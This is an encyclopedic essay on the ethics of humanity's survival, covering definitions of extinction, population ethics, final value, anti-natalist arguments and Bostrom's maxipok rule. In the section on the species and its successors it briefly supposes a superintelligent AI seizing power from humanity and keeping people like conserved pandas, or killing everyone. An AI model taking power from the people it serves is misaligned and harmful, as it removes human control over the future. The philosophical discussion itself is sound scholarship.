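# Human survival as an ethical objective, and when it conflicts with other goals

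## What it means for humanity to survive

Moral philosophers and researchers who study catastrophic risk ask whether humanity's survival matters, and what anyone should be willing to give up for it. Much of their vocabulary comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argued that people who act out of impersonal concern for humankind should usually give priority to maximizing the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe. He defines this as an event that ends humanity prematurely, or that permanently and drastically destroys its potential for a good future.

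Protecting humanity from extinction can reduce people's freedom. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a thought experiment in which advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth. If the world's governments formed a strong world government in response, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century would fall from 1% to zero. But there would also be less cultural and moral diversity and a lasting increase in authoritarian control, which together would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time than it would otherwise have been.

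Someone who wants only to maximize the chance of survival accepts the world government, but someone who multiplies that chance by the value of what survives refuses it. For the second person, a 99% chance of the full future is worth 0.99, while a certain but diminished future is worth 0.95. (This calculation gives extinction a value of zero and leaves out all other dangers. If the risk were 6% instead of 1%, the second person would accept the world government too.) Both people can sincerely say that they want humanity to have a future. Judging between them first requires specifying what must continue for humanity to count as having survived.

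### The species and its successors

In ordinary use, "humanity" means all human beings taken together, and it goes extinct when the last member of *Homo sapiens* dies. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, grants that this is roughly what a random person would answer, and that it makes extinction easy to recognise. Bostrom uses the word more broadly, to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, where "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species captures what people value. Our descendants might change so much, through evolution or by altering their own biology, that they could no longer interbreed with people of today. Bostrom thinks this need not be a catastrophe, but that permanently preventing all such change might be.

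Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, imagines a far future in which no human organisms remain, but many billions of minds run on computer hardware. These minds descend from scans of human beings, and each has a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. In this future, humanity is extinct if the word means the human species, but thriving if it means Earth-originating intelligent life. Mogensen expects many people to find this outcome very different in value from what they usually picture as extinction, which counts against defining humanity's survival in purely biological terms.

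In Salon (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres gives these outcomes separate names. Terminal extinction occurs when *Homo sapiens* disappears for good, final extinction when it disappears and leaves no successors, and normative extinction when its successors lack some attribute or capacity that matters. Mogensen's emulated minds are a case of terminal extinction without final extinction. Whether they are also a case of normative extinction depends on what those minds are like. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), Hilary Greaves finds that the best definition of a catastrophic extinction is the premature end of Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient, so she would want to know whether the emulated minds can feel anything. Emulations that reasoned and built but experienced nothing would count as humanity under Bostrom's definition but would lack the sentience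 that hers requires.

In the reverse case, the species survives but little else does. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a superintelligent AI that takes power from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* as people have conserved giant pandas. Earth-originating intelligent life also survives in this future, since both the people and the AI are intelligent. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that even if an AI takeover killed every human being, human-originating civilisation would continue in the machines. A person whose only goal was survival in that very broad sense would have no reason to prevent the takeover.

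Finneron-Burns rejects both meanings. Against the species definition she sets cases in which people remain and humanity, she thinks, does not:

- A catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but cannot rebuild the population.
- A virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science.
- Everyone alive leads a wretched life, for instance under a totalitarian world government.

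She challenges the broad definition with the example of a world of uploaded minds that think, create and flourish without human bodies. She proposes instead that humanity consists of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and by that standard it has ended in all of these cases. She draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams to explain why bodies should matter. From the point of view of the cosmos, it may make no difference whether humans or robots make the discoveries, but it can matter to humans, who feel a kinship with their own kind.

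Including flourishing in the definition of survival probably captures what many people care about. But it implies that humanity is already extinct on a planet of eight billion miserable people, which rules out by definition the question of whether it would be good for humanity to survive in misery. Anyone who wants to compare a grim survival with extinction needs separate words for the two. It is therefore clearer to reserve "extinction" for the end of humanity with no successors that count as human, and to argue openly about which successors count.

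Finneron-Burns points out that if humanity is something more than the individuals in it, its good can conflict with theirs. If climate change threatens extinction, for example, deep cuts in consumption might prolong humanity's life but make the people now alive worse off, since they would have to give up meat, travel and washing machines. She is not sure that the value of humanity could outweigh real suffering among its members.

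### Why the answer depends on the reason for asking

Mogensen argues that the right definition depends on why a person wants humanity to survive, and he does not choose one.

If human survival matters because humanity is a valuable thing that already exists, and people should conserve such things, then survivors must resemble present people in mind and body, and radically alien descendants do not count as human. If it matters instead because of the values that will govern the future, resemblance hardly matters. Present human values are no doubt badly mistaken in places, but they may still be a better starting point than the indifference of nature or the values of some successor species. On this view, descendants can become very strange, provided they do so for the right reasons. Whether they count as human depends on the steps that lead from us to them, above all on how their values changed.

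Two people can agree that survival comes first and still work towards quite different futures, because one may judge survival by resemblance to people today and the other by whose values govern the future. In the panda case, the people in the reserve are as human as anyone alive today, but their values have almost no influence on the future. The emulated minds might do well by the second standard if people chose to be scanned and handed on values they could endorse, but they would still fall short by the first if a living body is an important part of the resemblance.

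How often the disagreement matters depends on the date in question. Humanity will end at some point, so the useful question is whether it survives until a particular time. Mogensen gives reasons for choosing a time not too far off, one being that people now have more control over the near term. The nearer the date, the more likely it is that the end of *Homo sapiens* would also be the end of humanity on any other reading. Choosing a near date is compatible with expecting a long future, since a humanity that gets through this century might last for a very long time after it.

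How great a loss extinction seems depends on what we compare it with. If we compare it with the closest alternative, a world in which the same cause kills everybody slightly later, it may never seem much of a loss. Mogensen argues against this comparison with an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which a young woman steps off the kerb without looking and a bus kills her. If we compared her death only with being terribly injured and dying a few weeks later, it would hardly seem tragic, which cannot be right. We should instead compare it with a life in which the accident never happened. Similarly, we should compare extinction through an engineered pandemic with a world that had no such pandemic, not with one in which a few survivors struggle to stay alive. This approach is hard to apply to climate change, because a good deal of warming is already on its way and imagining a world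 without it would mean changing past events.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction and existential catastrophe overlap but are not the same. Even if humanity survived as long as physics allows, it would die out when the universe runs down. Greaves points out that nobody should call that a catastrophe in any sense that bears on decisions, and Bostrom calls it a success, provided that humanity has first realised a reasonably large part of its potential. Bostrom counts extinction as catastrophic if it is premature, a qualification he seems to have added later. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his 2002 definition, which refers simply to an outcome that would "annihilate" Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

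Catastrophe without extinction is easier to imagine. Besides the panda case, Greaves lists a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can support far fewer people for the rest of its habitable life. Definitions usually cover such cases by referring to lost potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

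Greaves finds "potential" hard to define. Suppose a global dictatorship has only about a 1% chance of falling before humanity dies out. If potential means the best future that is still possible, the takeover has destroyed none of it, because the best future remains possible. Yet the takeover looks like a clear case of existential catastrophe. She prefers to use expected value, the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. An existential catastrophe is then an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where "large" might mean 90%, or perhaps 50%. The dictatorship easily meets this definition, but the world government in the opening example does not, because it removes only 5% of the expected value. A rule that covers only existential catastrophes would leave out that loss, even though it is permanent.

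Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes, all defined in terms of technological maturity. This is his term for having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A technologically mature civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes and redesign its own biology, though it would not have to do either.

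| Class | What happens | Example | Does it take a value judgement to identify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity | An engineered pandemic kills everyone | No |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | A stable world regime blocks all further technical change | No |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | Machines without consciousness replace people, and nobody is left to enjoy a very rich world | Yes |
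| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin them for ever | A hostile extraterrestrial civilisation destroys ours | Yes |

The last column has the odd effect that a peaceful farming people who lasted for a hundred million years and wanted nothing more would belong in the same scheme as the killing of everyone on Earth. Bostrom's general definition refers to potential for "desirable" development, which is a moral notion, but a society counts as permanently stagnant however good or bad life in it is. Bostrom regards the failure to reach maturity as an enormous loss on the face of it. But he also says that an existential catastrophe is not bad by definition, so the classification leaves open whether the farmers' life would be good enough.

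### The chance of lasting

The hazard rate is the probability that humanity goes extinct in a given period, if it has survived until that period begins. Write h1 for the hazard rate in the first period, h2 for the rate in the next, and so on. To be alive after T periods humanity must get through every one of them, so the probability of its survival is a product:

S(T) = (1 − h1)(1 − h2)...(1 − hT)

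Even a small annual risk of extinction becomes large over time. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, assumed a risk of 0.1% a year. At that rate, humanity's probability of surviving a century is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90.5%, which leaves about a 9.5% chance of extinction. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is only about 37%.

Nobody has measured the true annual risk of human extinction. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published an informal poll, mainly of academics who study global catastrophic risks. The median answer was a 19% chance of extinction before 2100, or roughly 0.23% a year if the risk is constant. Bostrom warns that these respondents may not represent experts more widely, and that all such estimates depend heavily on subjective judgement.

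Because the terms multiply, a measure that removes danger in one period raises the chance of reaching every later date by the same proportion. If the world government eliminates a 1% risk this century, humanity becomes about 1% more likely to be alive in any later century. This holds only if the measure doesn't change the other terms. Each hazard rate must include extinction from all causes, including any the measure itself creates. S(T) also doesn't reflect what kind of life continues, so a free civilisation and a permanent tyranny with the same hazard rates have the same S(T).

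### After 1945

For most of history people could do very little about any of these terms. Asteroids and supervolcanoes have threatened humans for hundreds of thousands of years without wiping them out, which is good evidence that natural dangers add little to the hazard rate of a single century. Survival became a practical moral question with the first atomic bomb in 1945 and the nuclear build-up of the Cold War. Bostrom suggests that before then there were arguably no significant existential risks that people could influence. Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 of destroying mankind "as we now can", but some four decades later Finneron-Burns said that philosophers had largely neglected the ethics of extinction until quite recently.

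Bostrom thinks humanity was also lucky that nuclear weapons need weapons-grade fissile material, which is rare and expensive to make. If anyone could have built a weapon of similar power at home, civilisation might already have ended. Mogensen adds that further powerful technologies are on the way, while humanity still lacks the wisdom, institutions and scattered settlements in space it would need to live with them for long. Ord concludes that the present level of risk is unsustainable and that this period is unlikely to last more than a few centuries, because humanity will either reduce the risk or succumb to it.

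## Reasons for wanting humanity to survive

Most ways humanity might go extinct would kill billions of people early and painfully, which would obviously be terrible. But billions of people will die anyway, many of them early and in pain. Mogensen notes that extinction seems different because it would leave no survivors. Émile Torres therefore separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. People who agree that the process would be terrible can still disagree about whether the absence of people afterwards would be a further loss.

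We can isolate that question by imagining a quiet ending, as *Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo, 2024) does. No catastrophe happens, but at some point no more children are born, and the last generation dies naturally around 2200. If this would still be bad, it must be because of the lives that nobody will live or something about humanity itself. Some philosophers accept neither reason, and a few think the quiet ending would be an improvement.

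### The lives that nobody would live

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the people in the world.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity than between that war and one that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the two wars is very much greater. With today's population of about eight billion, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion people and leave 80 million alive. Killing those 80 million as well would raise the death toll by only about 1%, but it would also prevent the existence of all their possible descendants. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Parfit wrote that if the whole of this possible history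 were a single day, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second.

Bostrom estimates that if a billion people can live on Earth sustainably for a billion years, there will be at least 10^16 future lives of about a century each. That is more than a million for each person now alive. The figure leaves out any settlement of space and any minds that run on computers. If such minds are possible, Bostrom's lower bound rises to 10^52 lives of ordinary length, but this would require much more speculative technology. Parfit's conclusion does not depend on that larger estimate, or on humanity lasting a billion years. A population of a billion that lasted only another million years would still add 10^13 lives, over a thousand times the present population.

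A count of lives does not show how bad it would be to lose them. Bostrom gets from one to the other by assuming that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it takes place or on whether the person exists yet. Together these assumptions come to the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's lifetime wellbeing:

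V = w1 + w2 + ... + wN

Each additional life worth living raises V by the same amount, however many people there are already.

Much of the case for human survival depends on treating people who do not exist yet like people who do. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, which excludes the people whom extinction prevents from existing. The smaller war kills 7.92 billion people, and the larger war kills another 80 million. If we count only deaths, and count them equally, the difference between peace and the smaller war is 99 times the difference between the two wars, and the majority that Parfit disagreed with is right.

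The argument still works on some alternatives to the total view. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount c from each person's wellbeing before adding, so a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above c. If future lives are well above that level, extinction is still an enormous loss. But if they fall between zero and c, a longer human history makes the world worse, even though the lives are worth living. On the average view, extinction can also be bad, but the size of a very large future population hardly matters. If people so far have averaged 5 units of wellbeing and future people would average 6, survival raises the average for all of history to almost 6, whether there are 10^14 future people or 10^16.

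These alternatives attract philosophers partly because the total view implies that, for any population with wonderful lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion and found it very hard to accept, although he thought the loss of future people would be immense.

### Creating happy people and creating miserable people

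Many people think that a couple has a strong reason not to have a child who would only suffer, but no comparable reason to have a child just because it would be happy. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. Applied to outcomes, it means that adding miserable lives makes the world worse, while adding happy ones makes it neither better nor worse. If that is right, Bostrom's 10^16 future lives give us no reason to want humanity to survive.

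The philosopher Nils Holtug argued in 2004 that the asymmetry favours extinction. A few of the billions of people still to come would surely be miserable. Their misery would count against creating them, but everyone else's happiness would not count in favour of creating anyone.

Mogensen replies that Holtug assumes that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall, and that people who accept the asymmetry have good reason to reject this. One of his examples, taken from Tomi Francis, involves three people. The numbers give each person's lifetime wellbeing, and a number below zero means a life not worth living.

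| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea alone | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| Two modest lives added | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One bad and one good life added | 5 | −1 | 5 |

According to the asymmetry, Afryea alone is no better than the middle outcome, which adds two modest lives that are worth living. The bottom outcome seems better than the middle one, because the same people exist in both and Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. If Afryea alone were better than the bottom outcome, it would also have to be better than the middle one, which the asymmetry denies. So adding one miserable life and one happy life need not make things worse. Happy lives can cancel the badness of miserable ones even though they add no value of their own. John Broome, who discovered this feature of neutral lives, calls it greediness.

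Greedy neutrality can also cancel good things. If Afryea is again alone at 5, raising her to 6 and adding Beom-seok at 1 looks like an improvement, since she gains and adding him is neutral. But this outcome is worse than both of them having 5, which is more equal and has a higher total. The asymmetry implies that two people at 5 are no better than Afryea alone at 5, so the outcome with 6 and 1 cannot be better than Afryea alone at 5 either.

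Someone who accepts the asymmetry but wants humanity to survive for another reason, such as its art or science, therefore faces a problem. They cannot simply add the value of the art to billions of neutral lives and conclude that survival is better, because the neutral lives may cancel that value. Broome thinks we should give up the idea that happy lives are neutral. But he has not settled how good a life must be to improve the world, so he does not say that losing all those future lives would be bad. He expects only that it would make the world either much better or much worse.

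### Humanity itself as the thing worth keeping

Johann Frick accepts the asymmetry but still thinks that we should want humanity to continue. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. He thinks humanity is special because of capacities such as complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, the making of art and science, and a sense of history. He also holds that if something has final value and can last, as a species or a language can, then valuing it properly includes wanting it to survive. This does not apply to a concert, which it is right to savour and let end.

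Frick's view and the total view differ on whether it matters how people are spread over time. Trillions of happy people could all live at once and then die out, or the same number could be spread over a very long history. On the total view, these futures are equally good. Frick prefers the long history, because cherishing something does not commit us to wanting more copies of it. Finneron-Burns objects that this reasoning works for the Great Sphinx of Giza but not for humanity, which is more like a forest. A forest lasts only if new trees are planted or allowed to grow, just as humanity lasts only if people have children. Frick can accept this, since caring for a forest requires enough new trees to replace the old ones, not as many as the land will hold. But as Finneron-Burns says, this leaves it unclear how many people are enough.

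Frick also imagines successive generations that each start from nothing because they don't know earlier ones existed. The species would survive, but he thinks much of what we mean by humanity would be lost. This suggests that he values humanity's survival partly for the connection between generations.

Samuel Scheffler argues that living people depend on those who will come after them. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal old age but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after their death. He expects that many would still lose heart, and that work such as cancer research would come to seem pointless. In a Boston Review piece of the same title, he concludes that, in one specific sense, our own survival matters less to us than the survival of the human race. If humanity were about to disappear, we would find it much harder to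 keep treating other things as important.

This argument assumes that much of what people value depends on future people existing, and that people have good reason to protect what they value. It gives people little reason to want humanity to survive if they would enjoy life just as much after learning that humanity will die out. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler adds reasons that do not depend on anyone's attachments. He thinks the value of humanity itself gives people reason to extend the chain of generations indefinitely, in conditions that allow future people to flourish.

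In 1989 the philosopher Robert Adams proposed that we see the human future as a vast shared project, or a network of overlapping ones. It includes the search for knowledge, the arts, the hope for a more just society, and people's hopes for their children and grandchildren. Adams argues that we owe this project some loyalty and that its continuity matters. He thinks the shape of human history matters beyond the quality of its separate moments, just as the shape of a person's life does.

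In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) makes the related argument that humanity has reason to continue because of what people have yet to do. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but many of its most exciting breakthroughs in science, politics and morality are only a century or two old. Knutzen thinks it would be a shame for humanity to end when this progress has only just begun. He contrasts this view with Scheffler's concern for people's attachments, which favours keeping a culture much as it is and could be satisfied by one that never changed. The philosopher G. A. Cohen's conservatism about existing valuable things has a similar tendency. Knutzen's reason for continuing might one day no longer apply, if the most important tasks can be finished.

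Not every worthwhile task is a reason to keep humanity going. Making sure everyone has enough to eat is probably more urgent than sending another probe into space. But Knutzen points out that we owe food to whoever exists, and nobody would create people in order to feed them. Finding out whether intelligent life exists elsewhere, however, might be a reason to carry on. Parfit also described people who believe that the highest achievements in science, the arts and moral progress still lie ahead, and that losing these would be the worst thing about extinction.

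Knutzen's distinction poses a problem for the argument of Hans Jonas, the German-born philosopher who wrote *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). Jonas argued that modern technology has given people power over whether there will be a human future at all, and that ethics therefore needs a new rule: act so that the effects of your action are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. He did not think future people have a right to be born. He based the duty on the claim that human beings can take responsibility, and that the existence of such beings places an obligation on those who could end it. But the fact that people have responsibilities whenever they exist does not imply that there ought always to be people. Jonas also needs the premise that a world is better for containing responsible beings, which brings his argument close to Frick's.

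In a 2020 paper that Fanciullo quotes, Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that letting humanity end would wrong the earlier people who made grave sacrifices for future generations and for the long-term future of the species. On their view, those sacrifices will be worthwhile only if future generations exist and have lives worth living. But many of the sacrifices have already achieved their aim. Someone who died in a war for her grandchildren's freedom did not die in vain if the grandchildren lived free, even if humanity ends in 2200. The argument works best for projects whose benefits are mostly still to come. It also requires that we can wrong the dead, and Knutzen is sceptical that debts to the past explain why extinction would be bad.

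### Fanciullo's continuum

Fanciullo's objection applies to Frick, to Scheffler's later argument, and to Kaczmarek and Beard. They all hold that humanity's survival has some value beyond the wellbeing of future people, but none thinks it is worth having in all circumstances. Frick wants humanity to flourish rather than just endure grimly, and Scheffler and Kaczmarek and Beard add similar conditions. Fanciullo asks how bad life would have to become before extinction was no worse than survival.

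He begins with a future in which every life is barely not worth living, and supposes that defenders of final value would agree that this is worse than extinction. If every life were barely worth living, survival would be better. He then changes the lives one at a time, from barely bad to barely good, and compares each future with extinction. At some point in this sequence, survival must stop being worse than extinction.

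Some invented numbers help here. Suppose that there will be 1,000 future lives, each worth either +1 or −1, that extinction is worth 0, and that humanity's survival has an additional value of V. If k of the lives are bad, survival is better than extinction whenever

1000 − 2k + V > 0

If only wellbeing matters, V is zero, and survival stops being better once half the lives are bad. Someone who believes in final value has to say whether survival is still better at the next step, with 501 bad lives and 499 good ones. Fanciullo considers three answers.

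- **Survival is worse than extinction as soon as total wellbeing is negative.** Final value then changes the verdict only when there are exactly 500 good lives and 500 bad ones. Fanciullo asks why anyone should bother with a value that does so little.
- **Survival is still better.** The verdict then changes later, at 550 bad lives if V is 100 and at 600 if V is 200. Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose between such figures.
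- **The two are imprecisely equal.** Parfit used this phrase for cases such as Einstein and Bach, neither of whom was the greater genius, though one more paper by Einstein would not have settled the matter. Survival and extinction might be related in this way over a long stretch of the continuum. But survival has to become plainly worse at some point before all 1,000 lives are bad, or else at the very last life, and Fanciullo finds any particular point arbitrary.

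Defenders of final value can accept that they don't know where the line falls. People often have to weigh unlike things, such as restoring a cathedral and treating the sick, without being able to say how much of one is worth how much of the other, and nobody concludes from this that cathedrals have no value. Fanciullo concedes that he has not shown these views to be false, and that there may be a fact about where the line falls that nobody can see. But he thinks our ignorance should still make us suspicious, particularly when the rival view always gives a clear answer.

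That clarity comes partly from Fanciullo's stipulating which lives are barely good and which are barely bad, but no one can stipulate this for real lives. Mogensen says the idea of a life only barely not worth living is itself very unclear. A person who cares only about wellbeing still has to decide how much joy makes up for how much grief, and may draw that line just as arbitrarily.

Final value can still matter on the first of the three answers. Suppose that V is 100 but counts only when total wellbeing is not negative, and that the wellbeing of future people would come to +10. Survival is then worth 110 instead of 10. If the present generation had to give up 50 units of wellbeing to secure that future, the sacrifice would be justified only if final value were counted. So final value can affect how much people should sacrifice for survival even where it does not affect whether survival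 is better than extinction. The drawback is a sudden drop at zero, where making one life slightly worse can remove the whole 100. V could instead shrink gradually as lives got worse, but then someone would have to specify how quickly.

Fanciullo gives no good reason to think that humanity lacks final value, but he shows that nobody knows how much it has. Frick does not try to say how much. In a note to his paper, Frick also declines to take a stand on how weighty the reasons for survival are, or on what exactly they are reasons to do. These open questions matter to anyone who wants survival to override other goals.

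### Who could complain about extinction

Finneron-Burns approaches extinction through the contractualism of T. M. Scanlon, on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. Scanlon limits the grounds for rejecting a principle. They must be reasons that individuals have on their own behalf, so the impersonal value of art or of the species does not count. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

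- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people pain or death.
- It would cause them psychological trauma.

Only the last two reasons pass Scanlon's test. The loss of civilisation fails because it is impersonal. The absence of future people also fails, because people who never exist bear no burden, so nobody can complain on their behalf.

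On this view, a nuclear war that killed everyone would be a terrible wrong, but the quiet ending would wrong nobody if people freely chose it and did not suffer from it. Scheffler's thought experiment suggests that they might suffer a good deal. If the last generation found its work pointless and its old age desolate, it would have complaints that Finneron-Burns accepts as valid. Her view also concerns only wrongness, so a contractualist can still think that extinction by an asteroid nobody could have deflected would be a great misfortune, even though it would wrong no one.

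In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019), Beard and Kaczmarek argue that contractualists need not ignore people who might never exist. They draw on a late paper in which Parfit proposed that an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than another outcome would have. Parfit thought that existing can be good for a person even though it is not better for them than never existing. If humanity ends, the people who would have had good lives miss that benefit. Beard and Kaczmarek see no reason for contractualists to consider complaints about burdens but not complaints about withheld benefits.

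Beard and Kaczmarek prefer this to treating non-existence as a life with zero wellbeing. That would give every possible person a serious grievance against almost any principle, because almost anything people do affects who comes to exist. Their own reply risks the same problem, since it also gives possible people a claim. They answer that this claim need not be as strong as an existing person's claim to the same benefit.

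That seems a reasonable solution, but it does not restore the astronomical stakes of Parfit's original argument. Scanlon's contractualism is based on what each individual could object to and does not let anyone add the objections together, so 10^16 weak claims would not combine into an overwhelming one.

### Whether it matters when humanity ends

In *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), James Lenman points out that humanity will end eventually whatever people do, and asks why anyone should mind whether this happens sooner or later. If the total number of human beings does not matter, he finds it hard to see why a later end should be better from a timeless and impersonal point of view. He also denies that human history has a natural narrative shape that an early end would spoil. This denial conflicts with the views of Adams and Knutzen.

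An obvious reply to Lenman is that it matters whether a person dies at thirty or at ninety, even though everyone dies. But a person who dies at thirty loses years that she would have lived and wanted to live. Humanity has no experiences of its own, so if future people do not count, it is not clear who loses anything when it ends early. Frick would answer that a loss need not be a loss to someone, just as the destruction of a great painting is bad even if the painting feels nothing. Whether Lenman is right therefore depends largely on whether humanity has final value.

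Lenman thinks each generation has its own reasons to want humanity to outlast it, because of its children and its unfinished work, so he does not conclude that people should be indifferent to extinction. Because these reasons apply to every generation until the last, there is never a time when the people alive ought to welcome extinction.

The philosopher Toby Handfield also thinks that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of its final generations. But he argues that impartial reasons are likely to reverse eventually and favor hastening the end, perhaps because conditions have become so bad that most new lives would be miserable. Nothing in this argument suggests that the reversal is near. If it happens, our descendants might owe it to those they love to carry on, despite also owing it to the world to stop.

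### The case that extinction would be better

David Benatar thinks people should stop having children now. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence is always a harm. He claims that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. Since every life contains some pain, he concludes that existing has a disadvantage compared with never existing, and that its pleasures do not count as advantages.

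Mogensen argues that Benatar makes the same mistake as Holtug by assuming that a bad thing and a neutral thing must add up to something bad. He also derives an awkward result from Benatar's own claims. Suppose Csaba could live through two periods of mild pleasure, worth 1 each. Benatar accepts that a painless life like this is no worse than never existing. Now suppose Csaba could instead have a period of bliss worth 5, followed by slight suffering worth −1. This life seems better than the mild one, so it cannot be worse than never existing. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would apparently have to deny that pain at one time is ever worth bearing for greater happiness at another.

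Benatar also thinks that people greatly overrate their lives. Mogensen cites a set of international surveys in which about 84% of respondents described themselves as very or quite happy. These answers may well be too cheerful, but to show that nearly all of these people were wrong about whether their lives were worth starting, Benatar needs a standard of a good life with more authority than their own judgement.

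Even if Benatar is right, his view does not justify mass killing. He distinguishes lives that are not worth starting from lives that are not worth continuing. He wants humanity to die out by having no more children, and he objects to most other ways it could happen.

Negative utilitarianism holds that the better outcome is always the one with less suffering, however much happiness is lost. In 1958 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued that this would seem to favour using a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly, since everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little. Smart thought this refuted the view, and few philosophers now defend it. Mogensen adds that the argument overlooks other animals. They would go on suffering if humanity vanished, possibly more than before, so the view clearly favours only the end of all creatures that can suffer.

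The case for extinction that is hardest to dismiss is also based on concern for animals. The philosopher Todd May argued in 2018 that people torment animals so much, and are so likely to continue, that we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable. The United States alone produced nearly nine billion broiler chickens in 2007. These birds grow so top-heavy that they spend most of the day lying down, often in dirty litter that gives them blisters and sores. Numbers of wild land vertebrates fell by an average of 28% over about forty years. These animals need not die out with humans, since an engineered pandemic, for instance, would be unlikely to wipe out distantly related species.

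The complaints about farms and about the wild depend on different judgements of what animal lives are like. The loss of wild animals counts against humanity only if their lives are worth living. Many species produce enormous numbers of young, almost all of which die before they can breed, and some writers conclude that suffering outweighs happiness in nature. If they are right, the decline in wildlife counts in humanity's favour, though Mogensen thinks their arguments are far from conclusive. If wild lives are slightly good, the total view could imply a version of the repugnant conclusion in which a world full of animals is better than one with a smaller number of flourishing people.

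How strongly animal farming counts against human survival depends largely on how bad the animals' lives are. The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk deny that broilers (chickens raised for meat) have lives not worth living, noting that the birds have ample food and water and that only about 5% die before slaughter. Others call them the most wretched of all farm animals. Mogensen describes a version of the total view on which the higher goods of human life, such as understanding and creativity, outweigh any number of lives that are only slightly bad. Someone who accepts this view and thinks broilers' lives are at worst slightly bad can reject May's conclusion, even if humans never stop farming chickens. But this argument relies heavily on the superiority of human goods, which humans may be biased in judging.

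A simpler reply is that people could stop treating animals this way without dying out. May's argument is a prediction about what humanity will do, so it weakens if people close the worst farms. Toby Ord argues that humanity's survival could also help other species. In roughly a billion years the brightening Sun will threaten all life on Earth, and probably only our descendants' technology could save it.

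## From valuing survival to maximising its probability

Parents want their children to stay alive, but most still let them swim, cycle and cross the road. They value a child's survival without maximising its probability, because they want other things for the child too and because the extra safety would often be slight. People who want humanity to survive don't have to maximise its chances either. Frick, for example, thinks humanity has final value but does not say how much. Someone could accept his view and still refuse to give up much for a slightly better chance of survival.

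Bostrom thinks that the chance of survival should usually come first. His rule, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The argument for it has four premises:

- The future that a catastrophe would destroy is vastly more valuable than anything else at stake today.
- People can change the probability of a catastrophe.
- The other effects of what people do now are small in comparison, or fade with time.
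- When outcomes are uncertain, the best choice is the one with the highest expected value.

If all four are true, even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth more than any ordinary benefit, such as saving a billion lives today.

### How well the premises hold up

Bostrom's case for vast stakes begins with his estimate that at least 10^16 people could still live on Earth. Lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point means lowering it by 10^-6 × 10^-2, or 10^-8, so the expected gain in lives is

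10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8

This is 100 million, which agrees with Bostrom's claim that such a reduction is worth at least a hundred times a million lives. He then repeats the calculation for 10^52 lives run on computers, a figure he gives only a 1% chance of being right. He values a reduction of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. This is too low, since his inputs give 10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20, or 10^30.

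These figures count the people who could live, which may be far more than ever will. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2023), cites a projection by the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman everywhere. Bostrom's reduction of 10^-8 would then be worth 200 to 300 lives. Fertility is now about 2.3 worldwide, and in most rich countries it has been below the replacement level of about two for decades. Thorstad doubts that high-fertility groups or new technology will reverse the decline. But the projection assumes that fertility stays below replacement for many centuries, and a small, lasting rise at any time would invalidate it.

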